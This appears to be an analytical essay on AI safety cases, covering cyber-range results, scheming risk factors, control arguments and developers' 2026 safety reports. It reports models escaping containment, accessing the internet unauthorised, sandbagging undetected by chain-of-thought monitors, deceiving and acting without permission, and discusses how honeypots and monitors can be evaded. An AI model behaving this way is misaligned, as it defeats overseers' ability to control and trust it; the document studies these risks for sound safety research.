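| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
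| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The increase hardly matters for an inability argument, because the three successes in April had already shown that the model had the ability under those conditions. The conditions were easy because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial technology, where the earlier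 version had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 7 August the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, its newest model. OpenAI hadn't yet established that Astra had this ability, but it paused any internal work with Astra if that work didn't meet stricter security requirements, as a developer does when it has to prove safety and can't.

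OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Most of the published evidence concerned unknown flaws. Astra found some in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. It also used two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test only known ones.

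The newest result is more relevant to attacks that start from a high-level goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

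Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. No security team responded to the attacks, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step, though real networks have misconfigured routers too. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but he cautions that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

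These results support part of the case for precursors, because models solved isolated puzzles first, then a weakly defended network, then a hardened one. But only eight months separated AISI's reports on The Last Ones and Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it in every completed run. AISI designed the test but misjudged how long the warning from earlier results would last. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

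### What remains of the cyber template

For these models, developers can no longer credibly make the most specific claim in Goemans and colleagues' template, which is that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The claim that such a model can't raise a data analyst to apprentice level is also hard to defend. AISI didn't measure how much the models help people, so this claim hasn't been tested directly. But a median run against Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and the analyst in the template can spend up to $1,000. If the model carries out the whole attack, the analyst's own skill matters much less. The analyst would still need a way into the network and a model without safeguards. AISI had disabled the safeguards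 for its test.

The branch on novel attacks, which depends on the developer reacting in time, also looks weaker. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. This makes a new class of attack less speculative, although it isn't necessarily one itself. Speed is also a problem, because Barrett and colleagues' invented example allowed seven days to detect an attack and shut the model down, and GPT-6.2 Astra could finish ten median runs one after another in that time.

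The results don't undermine the template's method, which sets out what to argue if a model fails well-chosen tasks. A developer with a much weaker model can still use it. A model that passes the tasks also doesn't test the assumption that failing them implies inability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet OpenAI rated it High, so that failure alone would have been a poor reason to call it safe. Hacking results also provide little evidence about biological weapons or the other domains in a complete safety case.

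The template's example target was critical infrastructure, and nobody has shown here that a model can defeat an alert team defending a power grid. To support the inability claim, though, the developer would have to show that the model fails against such a team. Epoch AI cites sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence about the overall risk, but it doesn't establish inability, because safeguards or a shortage of capable attackers could explain it equally well.

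### Three factors in place of one

Once a model can do serious harm, the developer has to argue that it won't, or that something will stop it. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the claim changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to a claim that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard". Developers still need evaluations, but have to use them to answer different questions.

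For a model that might scheme, Balesni and colleagues split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(outcome | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each kind of evaluation provides evidence about one factor.

| Factor | Evaluations that bear on it | What the developer argues |
|---|---|---|
| The model can scheme | Tests of whether it can reason about oversight and plan around it | It lacks the ability to scheme |
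| It will scheme if it can | Honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave; studies of which training methods produce schemers | It has no inclination to scheme |
| Harm follows if it schemes | Tests of hacking, sabotage, persuasion and self-replication | It couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards |
| Harm follows if it schemes | Attempts by a red team to get around the safeguards | The safeguards would stop it |

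If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk is 0.1%, the example limit that Clymer and colleagues use. If new hacking results raise the probability of harm from 2% to 40%, the risk rises to 2%, twenty times the limit. The developer could get back to 0.1% with safeguards that reduce the probability of harm to 2% again, or with evidence that the model would scheme only 0.5% of the time rather than 10%. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that current methods would very likely give miscalibrated estimates of such probabilities.

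The evidence about inclination is the least developed, and they don't think a safety case can depend mainly on it yet. For example, OpenAI's honeypots gave models very hard hacking tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a real improvement in behaviour, but a scheming model might also pass because it recognises the honeypot or doesn't consider the opportunity worth the risk of discovery.

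A model might also deliberately misbehave only rarely. If it takes one real opportunity in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 honeypots for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, even if it can't tell honeypots from real opportunities. A million similar opportunities after release would produce about 100 attempts.

In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model is trying to cause harm and asks a red team to try to defeat the safeguards in its place. If the team can't, the developer argues that the model couldn't either. This is a narrower claim of inability, but it still holds only if the red team is at least as good as the model at defeating the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show this, although the team has some advantages. It can read the company's security procedures, and it can learn from failed attempts, while a model would probably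 get caught.

Capability tests therefore remain part of the argument. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is useful only if the model can't scheme without leaving visible signs there, so the developer has to test whether it can. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without such monitors detecting it, so for Astra, too, it is hard to claim that the model lacks this ability.

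The formula doesn't account for people who misuse a model, so the developer also needs evidence that the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried them all would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without these protections, so the developer must also keep control of the weights.

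## How developers' reports argue from evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication and left readers to work out why that made the model safe. If the safety case papers of 2024 changed what companies publish, later reports should contain more of the missing argument. Five questions help to check this:

1. Is there a top-level claim about an outcome?
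2. Does the developer name its risk models?
3. Does it describe its elicitation and defend it as sufficient?
4. Does it state defeaters and answer them?
5. Does it explain what would make it withdraw the conclusion?

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its summer 2025 models was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion but not with every part of the argument.

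Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now requires such reports. Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model is above a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of how Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic publishes that assessment in a Risk Report covering all its models, while a system card covers one new model.

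Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
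5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the known and the context-dependent kinds.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the pervasive kind.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

These claims closely match the three factors that Balesni and colleagues proposed for scheming. Claim 1 concerns whether a model could scheme, claims 2 to 4 whether it would, and claims 5 and 6 whether harm would follow. Only claim 1 is an inability argument, similar to the one Phuong and colleagues made for 2025 models. It takes up about nine of the 38 pages Anthropic spends arguing for the eight claims. Judging by page counts, which are a crude measure, most of the argument now seems to rest on evidence about the models' inclinations and on safeguards.

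Goemans and colleagues assumed, without support, that the list of attack types in their cyber template was complete. Anthropic makes the same kind of claim explicitly, as Claim 7, and spends about two pages on it, so a critic who thinks of a missing threat knows which claim to dispute.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment. It rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and as very unlikely based on all four together.

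Whether that follows depends on how independent the four arguments are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such misalignment is 20% before considering the arguments, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each argument divides the odds by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to 0.3%. But if a model hides its misalignment whenever it suspects a test, the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment could both be misleading for the same reason. If all four arguments shared such a flaw, together they would count as only one argument, and the chance would be 7.7%.

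Anthropic also lists four limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are defeaters for particular claims. The first, for example, directly threatens claim 1. As worded, all four are still open, but Anthropic reaches its conclusion anyway. Under Assurance 2.0, it would have to refute each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

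The report includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude's review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't replace a review like METR's, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

Anthropic's overall conclusion became less confident over the summer. In July, it rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, arguing that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. By September, following the August report, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The reason is presumably the increased uncertainty that Anthropic mentions in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The two ratings don't cover exactly the same models.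 Still, Anthropic appears to have revised its top-level claim when the evidence got worse, which is how such claims are meant to be used in the safety case papers.

### The weapons judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 if it can give such help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

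For CB-1, Anthropic now relies on safeguards instead of arguing inability. For CB-2, it argues inability mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that it had judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

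Written out in full, the argument needs at least eight premises. The table shows how the card's executive summary deals with each.

| Premise | Executive summary |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 | Asserted, from the earlier judgement |
| Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the tests | Supported by the test results |
| Opus 5.5 still has several disqualifying weaknesses | Supported by the test results |
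| The remaining weaknesses stop it from replacing scarce experts | Asserted |
| An attacker's team can't make up for those weaknesses | Omitted |
| The tests cover the main routes to a novel weapon | Omitted |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability, and the model was trying | Omitted |
| The model will stay below CB-2 until the next assessment | Omitted |

The executive summary condenses a longer chapter, which may supply some of the omitted premises. But most readers will look to the summary for the reasons behind the judgement, and it omits the assumptions that make its comparison informative.

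The word "several" also matters, because if Mythos 5.1 had six disqualifying weaknesses and Opus 5.5 has overcome two, the conclusion holds only if the other four are enough to disqualify Opus 5.5. Anthropic claims only that they limit the model's ability to stand in for experts, not that they prevent it.

The comparison makes Opus 5.5's result depend on how well Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but found that this judgement relied heavily on a small number of human experts, possibly as few as three for chemical weapons. The experts had found the model lacking in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These qualities are hard to test in any other way, and another small group of experts could easily reach a different conclusion.

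The reviewers also suspected underelicitation in an automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Mythos 5.1 could use up to one million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of its sister model, Fable 5.1. The human participants had two to three hours each, and the reviewers estimated that such scientists earn $150 to $250 an hour, so each person's time would cost $300 to $750. Under METR's guideline of at least twice the human cost, the model's budget would be at least $600 to $1,500, or 12 to 30 times what it had. A larger budget might not have changed the score, but Anthropic could have shown this by reporting how the score changed as the budget grew.

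If both models had the same restricted budget, the comparison between them could be accurate and still understate what both can do. Comparing a new model with an old one cancels out some testing errors, such as those caused by an unusually hard task, but only when the question is which model is better. These errors still affect the CB-2 judgement, which requires knowing how far each model is from a fixed level of ability.

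thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts this kind of comparison for the previous Opus model, provided Anthropic has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. That condition is easy to overlook. If a model has the same ability at half the price, an attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts. thezvi also complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum, and that Anthropic now relies on "vibes" in that area.

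Small differences between successive models can also add up. If each new model can be three points better than the last and still count as only modestly different, the fourth could be twelve points better than the model Anthropic tested thoroughly. This isn't yet a serious problem, because Opus 5.5 is only one step from Mythos 5.1, but it is a reason for developers to repeat the full assessment at regular intervals.

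Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold, and calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the newer wording requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

The difference affects the premise about the attacker's team. A team that already has experts can supply its own strategic judgement, so a model with poor judgement might still help it a great deal. If the model has to replace the experts, its poor judgement is a much better reason to place it below the threshold. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible under the newer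 wording but would be much harder to reconcile under the older one.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards that it uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These give the public some protection if the CB-2 judgement is wrong, unless somebody steals the weights.

The summary's other claims vary in how much they commit Anthropic to. On cyber risk, the company sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, which is weaker than claiming that it can't. On AI research, the company reports that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. This claim is more useful because a sustained doubling could be observed and would be a reason to withdraw it. Anthropic cites external testing to support its judgement on AI research, but not its judgement on CB-2.

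Anthropic's cards do contain some information about elicitation. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations for sandbagging and refusals. thezvi reports that Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever revealing this in its written reasoning, and objects that this could stop being true just when it matters most. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had underelicited Opus 4.6 on a test of whether the model could time harmful actions to avoid being caught, and that this reduced its confidence in the result.

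### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. An argument about whether to release a finished model wouldn't have covered the break-in, because it happened before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

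The guidelines deal with technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of technical safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** The developer should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting its test environment, and should penalise attempts to do so. It should track how often the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
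- **Containment.** The developer should isolate the model, and use versions of the model from the same training run to look for ways out.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. The developer should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model by the company or its customers. They also rely very little on tests showing that a model lacks an ability. A developer that follows them would mostly make a control argument, with some evidence about alignment.

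OpenAI also uses capability evaluations to test containment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents from which they are supposed to be isolated. If they fail, OpenAI has some reason to think that a model in training would fail too. This is another inability claim, and it holds only if the attacking models are trying and are about as capable as the model in training, so there is good reason to use versions from the same training run.

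OpenAI writes in the November post that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model moves from research in isolated environments to use by OpenAI's employees and then to release, and it needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. "The protections are sufficient" would be a reasonable top-level claim for a safety case, because both the model and its access change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment.

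OpenAI has already had to use these controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control room that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

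As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case. It has published guidelines and a description of its process, so outsiders can judge the kind of evidence it wants but not whether any particular model met the standard. No independent body makes that decision. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review these determinations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

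### The five questions applied

| | Anthropic: Risk Report | Anthropic: CB-2 summary for Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: training guidelines | OpenAI: November post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | The model is below CB-2 | None; advice for future cases | Protections are sufficient at each stage |
| Risk models | Specific pathways, with an assessment of each | Novel weapons, without specific routes | Misaligned agents during training | Escape, internet access, forbidden contact between agents |
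| Elicitation | Admits that covert abilities may be stronger than believed | No description | Attacks on containment by models from the same run | Attacks on containment by teams of its strongest models |
| Defeaters | Four stated, all still open | None stated | Admits that cases will be less rigorous than in aviation | Isolation failed in July; added monitoring |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A significantly more capable model requires a new discussion | None stated | Alerts that pause a run; limits on test awareness | A model needs a safety review to advance |

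Developers' reports have improved most clearly since 2023 in their top-level claims and risk models. Anthropic's Risk Report comes closest to a full safety case, but it concerns misalignment, where capability tests are only part of the argument. The CB-2 judgement depends most on capability tests, yet its summary does worst on the five questions. This is a little surprising, because the safety case papers developed the inability argument in more detail than any other.

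It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to those papers. OpenAI has adopted the term "safety case", and the numbered claims in Anthropic's report closely resemble the structure that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommended. But OpenAI links its new requirements to the Hugging Face incident, and might have tightened its rules after that incident whether or not it used the term.

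### How far the results generalise

All these arguments assume that a model's behaviour in a test indicates what it will do or be able to do elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that evaluations are less accurate for a system with tools than for a single model, and less accurate still for several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

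OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work for long periods. It reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by employees revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a good way to check a fix, but it can't show whether the next model will fail in a new way.

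Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic also argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might answer the first question appropriately and then give dangerous information after the user gradually changes the context.

Some evaluators are more positive. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal. This is compatible with his warning, since evaluators have now seen models cheat in many settings.

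### Whether a company would stop

A developer that can't complete a safety case is supposed to delay development or release. Some people in the AI safety community doubt that companies will do this once AI systems outperform top human experts. One of them puts the chance that companies will succeed in making high-assurance safety cases at below 20% if such systems arrive within four years. A high-assurance case would have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime is very low, for example under 0.25%.

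The argument starts from how hard that would be. The developer would have to protect the weights against theft by the most capable states, which few people expect any company to manage in time, and it would also have to deal with scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model looked favourable, the sceptic might put the chance of scheming at around 3%, so a control argument or something similar would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of twelve. He thinks there is a substantial chance that the company couldn't do this and stay competitive.

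A company that waited until it could make the case might therefore wait for years while its rivals carried on. Its leaders could also persuade themselves that continuing was the responsible choice, because a careful company at the frontier can do more to reduce the danger from careless ones. The sceptic partly agrees and doesn't think the more responsible companies should stop on their own. He concludes that researchers should prefer tests that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that matter only if the result is reassuring.

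Events in 2026 partly support this argument, because companies did stop, at some cost. Besides its 11-day halt, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incidents.

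These delays lasted days or weeks. OpenAI made both of its decisions after bad results, an escape in one case and poor alignment scores in the other. They show that bad evaluation results can prompt a delay, but not that a company would hold back a model with no alarming results just because its safety case was incomplete. OpenAI came closest to doing that when it paused some internal work on Astra in August, but within weeks it was treating the model as Critical and had added safeguards.

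News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Under its proposal of 30 November, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed levels of capability. This would reduce the advantage of skipping the safety case only if the requirement were enforced, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI left enforcement open. The proposed measure of capability, perplexity, is also poorly suited to enforcement. It indicates how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

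The best reply to the sceptics is that even a safety case that falls short of high assurance lets outsiders see and dispute the developer's assumptions. METR disputed assumptions in Anthropic's pilot report, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 disputed a token budget. Even someone who expects a company to continue regardless may prefer to know that its judgement on biological weapons depends on a handful of experts. The sceptics could answer that an ordinary risk analysis would reveal the same information without implying that the system is safe. This seems right if the developer publishes its reasoning in either form, but a safety case also requires the developer to reach a conclusion, which reviewers can then reject.

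The reply depends on outsiders having enough access and time to find the disagreements. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed to five business days with Astra before its release but got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and set their extent. Independent evaluators are also hard to find in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, points out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those they are assessing.

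OpenAI has begun to give some outsiders much more access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company and includes rules on publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor with access to training data, source code and unreleased versions of a model could check many premises that a published summary leaves out.
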